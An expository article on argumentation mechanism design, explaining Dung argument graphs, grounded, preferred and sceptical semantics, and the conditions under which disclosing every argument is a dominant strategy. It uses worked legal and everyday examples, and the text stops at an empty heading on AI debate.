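# Argumentation mechanism design: rules of argument under which hiding and lying do not pay

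## How an argument becomes a game with private information

Argumentation mechanism design (ArgMD) combines game theory with the formal study of argument. It studies how the rules a judge uses to decide a dispute affect what the parties choose to tell her. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) introduced the field. In its model, each party privately holds some arguments, the judge applies a fixed rule to whatever the parties submit, and each party cares about which arguments the judge accepts.

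The founding paper illustrates the problem with a witness who has true evidence against the defendant but leaves it out because it would also damage her own character. A court can deter her from inventing evidence, because perjury, once discovered, discredits everything else she has said. Leaving evidence out is much safer for her, and Rahwan and Larson call this kind of lie almost impossible to detect. If punishment cannot deter her, the remaining hope is to find rules for weighing evidence under which she gains nothing by staying silent.

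Rahwan and Larson (2011), in *Logical mechanism design*, point out that every party to a trial chooses its witnesses and documents based on what the others may hold and how the judge is likely to reason. Whoever writes the rules of judgment must therefore ensure that the conclusions follow from the available information and that the rules leave little room for manipulation. Logicians had mostly worked on the first requirement.

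### Argument graphs

The judging rules come from Dung (1995), *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*. Dung's guiding idea was an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best". He set aside the content and inner structure of arguments and kept only the conflicts between them. In the version that ArgMD uses, an argument graph is a finite set of arguments with a record of which defeats which. One argument defeats another (Dung says "attacks") if accepting the first rules out the second.

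In the five-argument graph from the 2008 paper, arguments a2 and a4 both defeat a1, a3 defeats a2, and a5 defeats a4. For example, a1 could be "the defendant was in the shop, because a neighbour saw him there", a2 "the neighbour is short-sighted", a3 "she had her glasses on", a4 "it was too dark to see" and a5 "the shop lights were on".

A cautious judge starts with nothing accepted and works outwards. A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it defeats every one of that argument's defeaters. Write F(S) for all the arguments that a set S defends. The judge applies F over and over:

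- F(∅) = {a3, a5}. The empty set defeats nothing, so it can defend only arguments that have no defeaters.
- F({a3, a5}) = {a1, a3, a5}. Now a3 deals with a2 and a5 deals with a4, which gives a1 a complete defence.
- F({a1, a3, a5}) = {a1, a3, a5}. Nothing changes, and the judge stops.

The result is the *grounded extension*. Every graph has exactly one.

The judge can consider only the arguments presented to her. If nobody mentions a5, a4 has no defeater, and she accepts a3 and a4 and rejects a1. Whoever holds a5 can therefore get a1 rejected by withholding it.

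For some graphs, the cautious judge accepts no arguments at all. In Dung's example, one argument is that Nixon is not a pacifist because he is a Republican, and the other is that he is a pacifist because he is a Quaker. Each defeats the other, so F(∅) is empty, and so is the grounded extension. A bolder judge would notice that each argument defends itself by defeating its only defeater. She would look for a *preferred extension*, a largest set of arguments that contains no internal defeat and defends all its members. Here there are two, one with each argument, and nothing in the graph favours either. The judge faces no such choice in the shop example, because its graph has no cycles. Pan, Larson and Rahwan note in *Argumentation Mechanism Design for Preferred Semantics* that such a graph has a single preferred extension, identical to the grounded one.

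### Games with private information

Game theory predicts what self-interested agents will do under given rules. Mechanism design starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that would bring it about, which is difficult because agents have private information. Rahwan and Larson (2009), in *Argumentation and Game Theory*, suggest calling mechanism design reverse game theory.

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007), in *Popular information*, explains this with the sale of a piano. Erika owns the piano and values it at x. Peter values it at y, and neither knows the other's valuation. Both name a price at the same time, and if Peter's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. If both named their true valuations, they would trade exactly when y is greater than x, which is when a sale can benefit them both. But Erika does better by asking for slightly more than x. The sales she loses would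 have earned her almost nothing, and she gets a better price on the rest. Peter bids low for the same reason. Suppose valuations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each price is a linear function of the valuation. Then in the best equilibrium they trade only when y exceeds x by at least 0.25. If the piano is worth 0.4 to Erika and 0.6 to Peter, they don't trade, although both would gain from a sale at 0.5.

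Erika's valuation is her *type*, the private information on which her preferences depend. An *outcome rule* turns the participants' actions into an outcome, here a sale at some price or no sale. A *utility function* uᵢ(o, θᵢ) measures how much agent i, with type θᵢ, likes outcome o. A *strategy* specifies what an agent will do for every type it might have and in every situation it might face.

To predict behaviour, game theorists most often look for a *Nash equilibrium*, which is a set of strategies, one for each agent, such that no agent gains by changing its own while the others keep theirs. A domestic dispute in Rahwan and Larson's 2009 chapter illustrates the concept's weaknesses. Alice wants to go to the ballet and Brian to a soccer match. There is time for only one, so the two proposals defeat each other. Alice can also say that she is too sick to be outdoors, which defeats the match.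 Brian can say that his ex-wife will be at the ballet, which defeats the ballet. No argument defeats either objection. Each gets a utility of 2 from the preferred outing, 1 from the other and 0 from staying at home. The grounded extension determines the outcome.

If Alice proposes the ballet and pleads sickness while Brian only proposes the match, they go to the ballet, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. It is also an equilibrium for Brian to use his objection while Alice withholds hers, in which case they go to the match. There are two other equilibria with fixed strategies, and the theory does not predict which of the four will occur. Full disclosure is not an equilibrium. If both use all their arguments, both proposals fail and the couple stay at home.

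A *dominant strategy* is more dependable because it does at least as well as any other, whatever the other agents do. In symbols, with types fixed, strategy s is dominant for agent i if uᵢ(s, r) ≥ uᵢ(t, r) for every alternative t and every combination r of the other agents' strategies. An agent with such a strategy can follow it without knowing what the others hold or want, or even whether they are rational. In many games no agent has one. Alice doesn't, because she should plead sickness if Brian will keep quiet about his ex-wife, but not if he will mention her.

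Debate rules can vary in their turns, rebuttals and time limits, and a designer could hardly check every combination. The usual shortcut is to study *direct mechanisms*, in which all agents report their types once, at the same time, and a fixed rule chooses the outcome from those reports. The *revelation principle*, whose first version Allan Gibbard formulated in 1973, justifies this shortcut. If any mechanism achieves a given target in dominant strategies, then some direct mechanism also achieves it, with honest reporting as a dominant strategy. This is because an organiser could ask each agent for its type and then play the original game on its behalf, using the strategy that is dominant for that type. An agent that misreports only makes the organiser play a strategy meant for a different type, so it gains nothing. The principle is most useful for showing that a target is out of reach,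 because if no truthful direct mechanism achieves it, no other mechanism can achieve it in dominant strategies.

The principle does not imply that one should build direct mechanisms, since the organiser may face a heavy computation and the agents may value their privacy. It also does not guarantee that a judging rule that works for simultaneous submissions will work in a back-and-forth debate. When Alice and Brian take turns, one argument at a time, whoever speaks first gets their preferred outing by opening with the objection.

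### The translation

Rahwan and Larson fit argument into this scheme piece by piece.

| Mechanism design | ArgMD | In a trial |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The set Aᵢ of arguments that agent i is able to put forward | What a witness knows |
| Report | The set of arguments the agent submits | Her testimony |
| Outcome | The arguments the judge accepts | The court's findings |
| Utility | The agent's preferences over which arguments the judge accepts | Wanting an acquittal, say |
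| Target outcome | What the judge would accept if she knew every agent's arguments | The best-informed judgment |

Let Acc(X) be the set of arguments that the judge's rule accepts from a set X. The target is Acc(A₁ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ), the rule applied to all the arguments the n agents hold. The actual outcome is the same rule applied to all the arguments they submit. The two coincide if the agents submit everything, so the only difficulty is giving them an incentive to do so. A mechanism is *strategy-proof* if submitting exactly one's own arguments is a dominant strategy for every agent. A mechanism in which the judge accepts the grounded extension is strategy-proof only under certain conditions.

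Agents' types can overlap, since two doctors may know the same medical argument. A type contains arguments but no opinions about which argument defeats which. All the agents share one record of defeats, which Rahwan and Larson defend as reasonable where everyone uses the same logic. This is still a sizeable restriction, because people in real disputes often disagree about whether an objection succeeds.

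Utility is the least specified part of the model. In the 2008 paper, each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, like a politician who loses face whenever a point fails. A year later, in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*, Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé called that preference rare in practice. They instead gave each agent a single *focal argument* that it wants accepted, with its other arguments serving only as means to that end. The judge has no utility and, like an auctioneer, applies the announced rule to whatever the agents submit.

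### What "truthful" means

In this literature, a truthful agent discloses all the arguments it has and adds none. An argument in an agent's type is information the agent has. Pan and colleagues state that it need not be true, and that the agent need not even believe it to be acceptable. If a lawyer knows of an argument that she privately thinks is unsound, it is in her type. If she withholds it because she feels it would be wrong to use it, she has misreported, even though people would ordinarily praise her honesty.

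An agent can depart from truthfulness by hiding arguments or by making them up. The 2008 paper rules out made-up arguments by assuming an outside verifier, who checks whether an agent could really make the argument it puts forward and expels any agent caught inventing one. The argument may still be open to defeat, but it needs some plausible evidence behind it, so a suspect cannot plead that aliens had abducted him at the time of the crime. Rahwan and colleagues later dropped the verifier and allowed agents both to hide arguments and to make them up.

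A strategy-proof mechanism guarantees that the judge sees every argument the parties have. Her conclusions can still be false, because the grounded extension will include any false argument that nobody can defeat.

### The forerunner in economics

Economists had already asked how to design a debate. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, imagine a listener who must choose between two outcomes. Five equally important aspects of the world each favour one outcome or the other, and the right choice is the one that most of them favour. Two debaters, one for each outcome, know all five aspects, while the listener knows none. A debater can reveal only aspects that favour his own side, and he cannot lie.

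With unlimited time this would be easy, since the listener could ask one debater to show her three favourable aspects. Glazer and Rubinstein instead allow two arguments in total and look for the rules with the fewest wrong decisions over the 32 possible states of the world. If a single debater speaks and wins by showing any two favourable aspects, the listener errs in ten states. A better rule requires both aspects to come from the first three or both from the last two. Any three favourable aspects include such a pair, so a debater who deserves to win always can, and the listener errs in only four states. If the debaters speak simultaneously, with one argument each, she errs in at least five. The fewest errors, three, occur when one debater answers the other, but the rules that achieve this look strange. For instance, if the first debater opens with aspect 1, the second wins only by replying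 with aspect 2, although aspects 3, 4 and 5 are just as informative.

Rahwan and Larson generalised the simultaneous version. They allow any number of agents, each submitting any number of arguments, and they add an explicit defeat relation between arguments, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein's five aspects are independent of one another. They also replace the tailor-made winning conditions, which they call arbitrary in the 2009 chapter, with general rules such as the grounded extension. "Arbitrary" is slightly unfair, since Glazer and Rubinstein derived their rules as the best possible for a listener who can take in only two arguments. ArgMD does not limit how many arguments the judge can consider. Without that limit, the five-aspect problem is trivial. But when arguments can defeat one another, a problem remains even for a judge who can consider them all, because an argument that an agent discloses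 may help defeat another of its own.

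## A judge who accepts only fully defended arguments

The cautious judge accepts the grounded extension, which she builds step by step from the undefeated arguments. In Rahwan and Larson's 2008 example, this rule gives one of three agents a reason to withhold an argument. Agent x holds a1, a4 and a5, agent y holds a2, and agent z holds a3. Argument a1 defeats a2, a2 defeats a3, and a3 defeats both a4 and a5. Each agent wants the judge to accept as many of its own arguments as possible.

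Suppose x is a defendant who says that she was at home at nine on the evening of the theft (a4) and that she had not been in the shop's street all week (a5). The shopkeeper, z, has a recording that shows her outside the shop at nine that evening (a3), and the judge trusts a recording over the defendant's word. A former employee, y, says that the camera was stamping the wrong date on its recordings (a2). The defendant knows that a technician had corrected the date the day before the theft (a1).

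If everyone discloses everything, the judge accepts a1, since nothing defeats it. Because a1 defeats a2, she rejects a2 and accepts a3, which defeats a4 and a5. The outcome is {a1, a3}, and x has one accepted argument. If x hides a1, nothing defeats a2, so the judge accepts a2 and rejects a3. This leaves a4 and a5 with no surviving defeater, so she accepts them too. The outcome is {a2, a4, a5}, and x has two accepted arguments. By staying silent about the technician, x reverses the judge's decision on the other four arguments.

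### When disclosure is safe

The path from a1 to a4 has three defeats. An argument *indirectly defeats* another if a path of odd length leads from the first to the second, which includes direct defeats. Rahwan and Larson prove that if no agent's type contains an argument that indirectly defeats another in the same type, then disclosing everything is a dominant strategy for every agent. The theorem assumes that each agent wants as many of its own arguments accepted as possible, and that agents can hide arguments but not invent them. The paths may run through any agent's arguments, so x fails the condition because of arguments held by y and z.

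The proof rests on the lemma that a new argument can remove an accepted one only along a path of odd length. The 2008 paper omits the lemma's proof for lack of space, but it is short. Suppose the judge accepts b, someone then submits a new argument n, and the judge no longer accepts b. Some defeater of b must now be unanswered. If it is n, the path has length one. If it is an older argument c, then before n was submitted the judge must have accepted some argument d that defeats c, at an earlier stage of her calculation than b, and d must have dropped out as well. The same reasoning applies to d. Each round leads back to an earlier stage, so the search must end, and it can end only at an argument that n defeats directly. The path from n to b consists of that one defeat plus two more for each round, so its length is odd.

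The theorem follows by induction. The proof starts from any partial submission by an agent and adds the withheld arguments one at a time. No odd path leads from an added argument to any of the agent's others, so the judge still accepts all of those it accepted before, and may accept the added one too. The number of the agent's arguments that the judge accepts therefore never falls as the agent discloses the rest, whatever the other agents submit.

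In their 2009 chapter, Rahwan and Larson describe the condition as a kind of consistency. An agent's arguments must not openly defeat one another, and other agents must not be able to reveal a hidden conflict among them. They say that x in the example contradicts himself and has committed a fallacy of some kind. That seems harsh on the defendant, because her alibi and her knowledge of the technician are compatible until someone produces the recording.

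The condition also excludes the cases that made the problem interesting, such as a witness whose evidence would damage her own character. One of her arguments counts against her others, so the theorem does not apply to her. For agents whose own arguments cannot hurt one another, the theorem shows that the cautious rule gives them no other reason to stay silent, as an arbitrary rule might. An agent does not need to guess which arguments the others hold if it is sure that no possible argument could set its own against each other.

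The theorem depends heavily on the agents' utility function. Rahwan and Larson justify counting accepted arguments with the example of politicians who lose face when a point fails, and in 2011 they added that an agent might want to appear knowledgeable and so withhold whatever the judge may not accept. But the theorem's utility function gives rejected and withheld arguments the same value, zero. If rejection carried even a small penalty, an agent with a single argument would do better to withhold it whenever someone else was going to submit an unanswerable objection to it. Disclosure would then no longer be dominant, even though a type with one argument that does not defeat itself can easily satisfy the theorem's condition.

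### Whether the condition is necessary

The 2008 paper also claims the converse, that if the mechanism is strategy-proof, no agent's type contains a direct or indirect defeat. Together the two theorems would establish exactly which cases are strategy-proof. But the proof considers only the graph with the recording and the technician. It shows that an indirect defeat within a type *can* make hiding advantageous, while the converse requires that it always does.

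A small change to the graph shows that the mechanism can be strategy-proof even when one of an agent's arguments indirectly defeats another. In the new graph, a1 still defeats a2, a2 defeats a3 and a3 defeats a4, but a5 now defeats a3. Agent x again holds a1, a4 and a5, while y holds a2 and z holds a3. Rahwan and colleagues drew this graph in 2009 for agents with a different aim; the analysis here, which is not theirs, assumes that agents want as many accepted arguments as possible. Nothing defeats a1 or a5, so the judge accepts both whenever x submits them. Only a3 defeats a4, and a5 defeats a3. If x discloses everything, the judge therefore accepts all three of its arguments, whatever y and z do. No strategy can yield more than three, so disclosure is dominant for x. It is also dominant for y and z, who have one argument each and gain nothing by hiding it.

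Rahwan and Larson reached the same conclusion. In their 2009 chapter, they add a sixth argument to the original example, give it to x and let it defeat a3. With this change, x gets all four of its arguments accepted by disclosing them. They therefore present the condition as sufficient but not necessary.

For a fixed graph, the claim fails even under the stronger requirement that disclosure be dominant however the arguments are divided among the agents. In a graph with just two arguments, a and b, where a defeats b, an agent that holds both gets one accepted argument whether it discloses both or hides a. Disclosure remains dominant despite the open conflict within the agent's type, and no other division of the two arguments makes hiding profitable either.

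The claim does hold for a rule-maker who must allow for every graph and every type. If she lets types contain indirect defeats without further restriction, she cannot promise that disclosure is dominant, because she may face the case with the technician. That is a useful warning, but it does not tell her whether disclosure is dominant in a particular dispute.

### Agents who want one argument accepted

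In the 2009 paper by Rahwan and colleagues, each agent cares only about whether the judge accepts its focal argument.

This changes who has a reason to hide arguments. For example, x might hold only a1 and a4 in the plain chain from a1 to a4. If x wants as many of its arguments accepted as possible, it is indifferent, because disclosing both gets only a1 accepted and hiding a1 gets only a4 accepted. But if a4 is x's focal argument, x must hide a1 to get it accepted.

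Rahwan and colleagues show that the mechanism is strategy-proof if and only if, for every agent and every possible submission by the others, whenever the judge rejects the agent's focal argument under full disclosure, she would also reject it if the agent withheld any of its arguments. This condition nearly restates the definition of strategy-proofness. An agent with a focal argument can only win or lose, so no alternative does better than full disclosure exactly when every alternative loses whenever full disclosure does.

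The characterisation is correct, but Rahwan and colleagues concede that it is hard to apply. If an agent holds ten arguments and the others hold twenty between them, checking it directly means going through 2³⁰, or about a billion, combinations of submissions. They also point out that the result fits a wider pattern in mechanism design, in which a rule that is strategy-proof in every case must lack some other desirable property. In voting, for example, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that only a dictatorial rule is strategy-proof when there are three or more possible winners and no limits on voters' preferences. Positive results come from restricting the cases to which a rule applies.

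Their usable restriction is that none of an agent's arguments directly or indirectly defeats its focal argument. If this holds for every agent, disclosure is a dominant strategy. The proof uses the earlier induction, but starts from the focal argument and has to protect only that argument. The condition is weaker than the 2008 one because an agent's other arguments may defeat each other, as long as no odd-length path leads from any of them to the focal argument.

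Ordinary legal tactics can still violate it. Suppose a man is on trial for assault, and his focal argument f is that the court should acquit him. The prosecution argues that he struck the victim without cause (r), which defeats f. His lawyer has two replies: the man was somewhere else at the time (p), and he was there but acted in self-defence (q). Each reply defeats r, and they also defeat each other. If the lawyer submits both, every argument in the graph has a defeater, so the cautious judge accepts nothing and f fails. If he submits only p, she accepts p, rejects r and accepts f, so he does better to drop one of his replies. The path from q through p and r to f has three defeats, so q indirectly defeats f, although it also defends f by defeating r.

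This condition, too, is sufficient but not necessary, as Rahwan and colleagues show with their five-argument graph. With a4 as x's focal argument, x wins by disclosing everything, because a5 defeats a3. But if an ally of x holds a5, disclosure is no longer dominant for x, because a dominant strategy has to be best whatever the others submit. The ally might withhold a5, and then x wins only by hiding a1.

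### Agents who can invent arguments

All these results rely on the external verifier, who catches invented arguments but cannot detect omissions. Mechanism design with *partial verification* studies such settings, in which only some misreports are possible. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) cites the 2008 paper alongside that literature.

Rahwan and colleagues first asked what happens in ArgMD without a verifier. Their exact characterisation carries over, except that the judge must now reject the focal argument under any submission the agent could make from the whole graph, not just those that omit some of the agent's own arguments.

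An example with three arguments shows how a prosecutor who has nothing to hide and satisfies the earlier condition can still win by making something up. His focal argument is that the defendant was in the shop, because a neighbour saw him there. The defence replies that the neighbour is short-sighted. The prosecutor does not know whether she was wearing her glasses. If he submits only what he has, the judge accepts the defence's reply and rejects the focal argument. If he asserts that she had her glasses on, and nobody can defeat the assertion, the judge accepts it, rejects the reply and accepts the focal argument.

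Rahwan and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that no argument outside an agent's type directly or indirectly defends that agent's focal argument. Here one argument indirectly defends another if a path of even, non-zero length leads from the first to the second, like the one from the glasses through the short-sightedness to the sighting. If both conditions hold for every agent, disclosure is dominant even without a verifier.

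To see why, suppose an agent discloses everything and still loses. Then its focal argument has a defeater that no accepted argument defeats. By the first condition, that defeater cannot be the agent's own, so the agent cannot remove it by hiding anything. By the second condition, any argument that would defeat it is in the agent's type, so the agent has already submitted that argument and the judge has not accepted it. She has not accepted it because it too has a defeater that no accepted argument defeats. The same reasoning repeats back along the path until it reaches a defeater that no argument in the graph defeats. Rahwan and colleagues admit that the result "may appear obvious in hindsight", but describe the precise proof as "rather involved".

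The reasoning also suggests that a less powerful verifier could be enough. An invented argument can get a focal argument accepted only along a path of even length, for the same reason that a new argument can defeat an accepted one only along a path of odd length. If agents satisfy the first condition, the verifier needs to check only the arguments that defend the submitting agent's own focal argument. In the example, she would have to ask the prosecutor how he knows about the glasses, but she could let him invent anything that doesn't affect the sighting.

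Without a verifier, the two conditions together require an agent to hold every argument in the graph that defends its focal argument, including those that no other agent holds, and none that directly or indirectly defeats it. Arguments with no path to the focal argument cannot affect it. Anyone who knew the graph and the agent's focal argument could therefore list every relevant argument in the agent's type without asking the agent. The theorem thus removes the incentive to lie in cases where the agent has almost no private information to lie about.

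A dispute between two opponents can fit this description if each knows every argument for its own side and none for the other. Once a party has allies, the conditions rarely hold. Suppose a patient sues a hospital, and a nurse and an outside surgeon both support her claim. The nurse can answer the objection that the patient ignored instructions, and the surgeon can answer the objection that the operation was unavoidable. Both answers defend the patient's focal argument, so both would have to be in her type. If the nurse and the surgeon share the patient's focal argument, each would also need to hold the other's answer, but people call several witnesses because each knows something the others do not.

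Not every violation of this kind would mislead the judge. If the patient gives the surgeon's answer without having any basis for it herself, she has misreported her type. But the judge's decision depends only on the combined set of submitted arguments, so if the surgeon holds that answer, the patient has added nothing to what the judge should have heard. If the surgeon forgot to mention it, the patient may have repaired an omission. The harm comes when she supplies an answer that nobody holds, and a judge without a verifier cannot tell the two cases apart.

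## A judge who must choose between rival positions

Alice proposes the ballet and Brian proposes a soccer match. These are rival positions in the simplest sense, because each proposal defeats the other. Alice can also object to the soccer match because of her sickness, and Brian can object to the ballet because of his ex-wife. Neither objection can be answered. In their 2009 chapter, Rahwan and Larson work out where the couple go for every combination of statements if the grounded extension decides.

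| | Brian says nothing | Brian proposes the match | Brian only objects | Brian does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice says nothing | home | match | home | match |
| Alice proposes the ballet | ballet | home | home | match |
| Alice only objects | home | home | home | home |
| Alice does both | ballet | ballet | home | home |

If Alice and Brian both use all their arguments, they stay at home, because each one's objection rules out the other's proposal. Rahwan and Larson list four equilibria with fixed strategies. In two, the couple go to the ballet because Alice proposes it and pleads sickness, while Brian either proposes the match or says nothing. In the other two, they go to the match because Brian proposes it and mentions his ex-wife, while Alice either proposes the ballet or says nothing. The table also contains a fifth equilibrium, which Rahwan and Larson omit, where both only object.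 The couple then stay at home, and neither can change that alone. This outcome is unlikely because adding a proposal to an objection never hurts and sometimes helps.

If the judge tossed a coin whenever there were two preferred extensions, the game would hardly change. Only one entry in the table would be different, the one where each of them only makes a proposal. They would now go out, and each would have an expected utility of 1.5. But either could raise that to a guaranteed 2 by adding the objection, so the five equilibria would stay the same.

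### The order of speaking

Rahwan and Larson also let the couple take turns. Each may make one argument at a time, may not repeat one, and may not speak again after passing. Each knows what the other could say and what the other wants. Alice goes first and has three options:

- She can propose the ballet. Brian then brings up his ex-wife. Alice could still rule out the match, but that would leave them at home, so she passes and Brian gets his match.
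- She can pass, in which case Brian proposes the match and they go.
- She can plead sickness. The match is now out of the question before Brian has said anything. If he used his own objection, they would stay at home, so he keeps quiet about it, Alice proposes the ballet, and they go.

She therefore opens with her objection. If Brian goes first, he opens with his, and they go to the match. The arguments, the preferences and the standard for accepting arguments are the same in both cases, so the outcome differs only because a different person speaks first. Whoever designs a debate has to treat the speaking order as part of the rule.

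Glazer and Rubinstein define a debate by its procedural rules, which fix who may say what and when, and its persuasion rule, which turns the arguments into a decision. In one of their debates, only aspect 2 is a winning reply to aspect 1. Aspect 1 is not a winning reply to aspect 3, so if one debater raises aspect 1 and the other raises aspect 3, whoever spoke first wins. This persuasion rule gives the listener information, because a debater who replies to aspect 1 with aspect 3 reveals that aspect 2 does not support his position.

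### Choosing without favouritism

Pan and colleagues returned to simultaneous submission and asked what happens if the judge must accept a preferred extension. They assume that each agent has a focal argument. If the graph has no cycles, its only preferred extension is the grounded one, so the earlier theorems carry over.

If the graph has a cycle, the judge may have several preferred extensions to choose from. Pan and colleagues require that her choice depend on neither the names of the agents nor the names of the arguments. No deterministic rule can meet both requirements, and a graph with two arguments is enough to prove this.

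Suppose agent 1 holds argument a, agent 2 holds argument b, and the two arguments defeat each other. The preferred extensions are {a} and {b}. Suppose the rule picks {a}. Now swap the names of the arguments, so that agent 1 holds b and agent 2 holds a. Only the labels have changed, so the rule must still pick agent 1's argument, which is now {b}. Next, swap the names of the agents. This must not affect the outcome either, so the rule picks {b} again. But agent 1 now holds a and agent 2 holds b, as in the original dispute, where the rule picked {a}, so this is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out starting with {b}.

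Courts avoid this problem by giving up neutrality. When the cases for conviction and acquittal are evenly balanced, they favor the defendant and acquit. The cautious judge avoids it by accepting neither argument. Pan and colleagues tried choosing one of the preferred extensions at random.

### How a lottery rewards silence

The paper's example has seven agents, two of whom do not affect the result. The other five could be villagers arguing over the use of the village hall on a Saturday, a story that reproduces the paper's numbers. There are four proposals: a market from 9 to 12, a wedding fair from 11 to 3, choir practice from 2 to 5 and a dance class from 4 to 7. Two proposals defeat each other if their times overlap. The caretaker objects to the market because the car park is closed. The choirmaster wants his practice accepted, and he also knows that the car park has reopened. The other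 four villagers have one argument each.

If the choirmaster mentions the car park, the caretaker's objection fails and the market is possible. The three preferred extensions then correspond to three timetables: market and choir, market and dance, or wedding fair and dance. If the judge picks one uniformly at random, the choir gets the hall with probability 1/3. If the choirmaster says nothing about the car park, the objection stands and the market is impossible. The remaining timetables are the choir alone or the wedding fair and dance, so the choir's chance rises to 1/2.

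Every path between the hidden argument and the choir practice has even length, so the argument indirectly defends the practice and does not indirectly defeat it. It makes the market possible, the market competes with the wedding fair, and the fair competes with the choir. In a graph without cycles, an argument like this would be safe to disclose. It is unsafe here because the choir's chance in the lottery depends on the number of timetables. Exactly one timetable includes the choir whether or not the market is possible, but adding the market raises the total from two to three.

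Hiding the argument does not always help the agent, although Pan and colleagues say that it does whatever the odds, provided that every preferred extension has some chance and the odds do not depend on the arguments' names. Suppose that each additional accepted argument triples an extension's chance. If the choirmaster discloses everything, each of the three timetables has three accepted arguments, and the choir's chance is still 1/3. If he hides the argument, one extension contains the wedding fair, the dance class and the caretaker's objection, while the other contains only the choir and the objection. The choir's chance falls to 1/4, so he should disclose the argument. Under these odds, however, an agent can still gain by hiding an argument that its own focal argument defeats, because disclosing it could make a rival extension more likely.

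Pan and colleagues found a condition that makes disclosure dominant again for agents who can hide arguments but not invent them. No path may connect an agent's focal argument to any of its other arguments, even ignoring the direction of the defeats. The focal argument and the others then lie in separate parts of the graph, and each preferred extension of the whole graph combines one preferred extension from each part. For example, if an unrelated dispute about the village pond has two possible outcomes, they form six combinations with the three timetables. Two of the six include the choir, so its chance is 1/3 with or without the pond dispute.

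Pan and colleagues call this condition very strong. It excludes almost every agent with something useful to add, because an answer to an objection and a fact that damages a claim are both connected to that claim. An agent who meets the condition has no other arguments that bear on its focal argument, and it discloses the others only because it is indifferent to whether they are known. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so weaker ones may exist.

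### Accepting only what the rival positions share

The judge can also avoid the choice by using the *sceptical-preferred* semantics, under which she accepts only the arguments that belong to every preferred extension.

Suppose one witness says that Ann was driving the car and another says that Ben was. Each statement defeats the other, and both defeat the claim that the car's owner was driving. That claim defeats the argument that the owner is not to blame. This gives two preferred extensions, one in which Ann was driving and one in which Ben was. The owner is blameless in both, so the judge accepts that he is blameless without accepting either account of who was driving. As a result, nothing she has accepted defeats the claim that he was driving.

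The *ideal* semantics does not allow this. The judge accepts the largest set of arguments that is contained in every preferred extension and defends itself. In the car case, that set is empty. The ideal extension always includes the grounded one and is sometimes larger. If two arguments defeat each other and one of them also defeats itself, the cautious judge accepts neither, but the ideal extension contains the other.

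Both rules give a single outcome. Pan and colleagues find that agents gain nothing by hiding or inventing arguments under either rule, given the same conditions as with the cautious judge. Cycles make no difference, because a new argument can still remove an accepted one only along a path of odd length. Pan and colleagues conjecture that the result depends on having a single outcome, and they propose to test this on other rules that give one.

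In the village hall example, no event appears in every timetable, with or without the news about the car park, so the choirmaster gains nothing by staying silent and the judge hears everything he knows. The drawback is that she leaves all four proposals undecided, even though any of the three timetables would have given two villagers what they wanted.

### Outcomes that nobody could improve for free

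Economists would call the empty hall a failure of *Pareto optimality*. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other available outcome is better for one agent without being worse for another. In *Pareto Optimality in Abstract Argumentation* (2008), Rahwan and Larson asked which judging rules produce such outcomes. They compared all the positions that contain no internal defeat and include exactly the arguments they defend. A position's own arguments are accepted, the arguments they defeat are rejected, and the rest are undecided.

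The answer depends on what the agents want. Larson and Rahwan added the case of focal arguments in *Welfare properties of argumentation-based semantics*, a fuller version of the paper.

| What every agent wants | Which outcomes are Pareto optimal |
|---|---|
| As many of its own arguments accepted as possible | Only preferred extensions, but not always all of them |
| As few of its own arguments rejected as possible | Exactly the grounded extension |
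| As few of its own arguments undecided as possible | Only extensions that leave a minimal set undecided; if some leave nothing undecided, exactly those |
| All of its own arguments accepted, or else it does not care | At least one preferred extension, and possibly other positions |
| Its focal argument accepted | At least one preferred extension, and possibly other positions |
| As many of the others' arguments rejected as possible | Only preferred extensions, but not always all of them |

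A cautious judge, who accepts only the grounded extension, is best for agents who want to avoid having their arguments rejected. If she accepts any other argument, she must reject a defeater that she could have left undecided, which leaves the agent who holds it worse off. She is not always best for agents who want their arguments accepted and do not mind having them rejected. When two such agents hold one argument each and the arguments defeat each other, she accepts neither, although accepting either would benefit one agent without making the other worse off.

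A preferred extension can be wasteful too. Suppose a1 and a2 defeat each other, a3 and a4 defeat each other, and a4 also defeats a5. One agent holds a1, a3 and a5, the other holds a2 and a4, and both count accepted arguments. The four preferred extensions give them these totals:

- {a1, a3, a5}: three and none
- {a2, a3, a5}: two and one
- {a1, a4}: one each
- {a2, a4}: none and two

The third extension is dominated by the second, and the other three are Pareto optimal. Larson and Rahwan suggest choosing among such outcomes by a measure of social welfare. The first two extensions have the highest total, and of those two only {a2, a3, a5} gives each agent something.

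Pareto optimality concerns how well an outcome serves the agents given the arguments they have presented, while strategy-proofness concerns whether they can gain by not presenting their arguments truthfully. Larson and Rahwan assume that agents do not act strategically. A rule can have either property without the other. When two agents have one argument each and the arguments defeat each other, the cautious judge gives neither agent a reason to hide anything, but her verdict is not Pareto optimal if the agents want their arguments accepted. In the village hall, each of the three timetables is Pareto optimal for agents with focal arguments, but the choirmaster gains by staying silent when the judge chooses between them by lottery. If he does stay silent, the judge chooses from the wrong list of timetables, and an outcome that is optimal on that list may not appear on the right one.

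In a related problem, too, a rule can have one of the two virtues without the other. *Pareto Optimality and Strategy Proofness in Group Argument Evaluation (Extended Version)* (Awad, Caminada and colleagues, 2016) compares the agents of ArgMD to litigators and studies jurors instead. The jurors all see the same argument graph, and each submits an opinion on which arguments to accept, reject or leave undecided. A sceptical rule keeps the judgments that all jurors share and then withdraws any that lack a defence.

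Awad and colleagues considered eight kinds of preference, all based on how far the group's verdict lies from the juror's own. For all eight, the sceptical rule gives a verdict that is Pareto optimal among those that go no further than any juror's own opinion, but the rule is strategy-proof for only two. With the other six, a juror can sometimes gain by misreporting her opinion, but every such lie also benefits another juror and harms none. This is consistent with the optimality result because the lie can produce a verdict that goes further than the liar's honest opinion, and the result does not cover such verdicts.

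## The judge of a debate between AI systems

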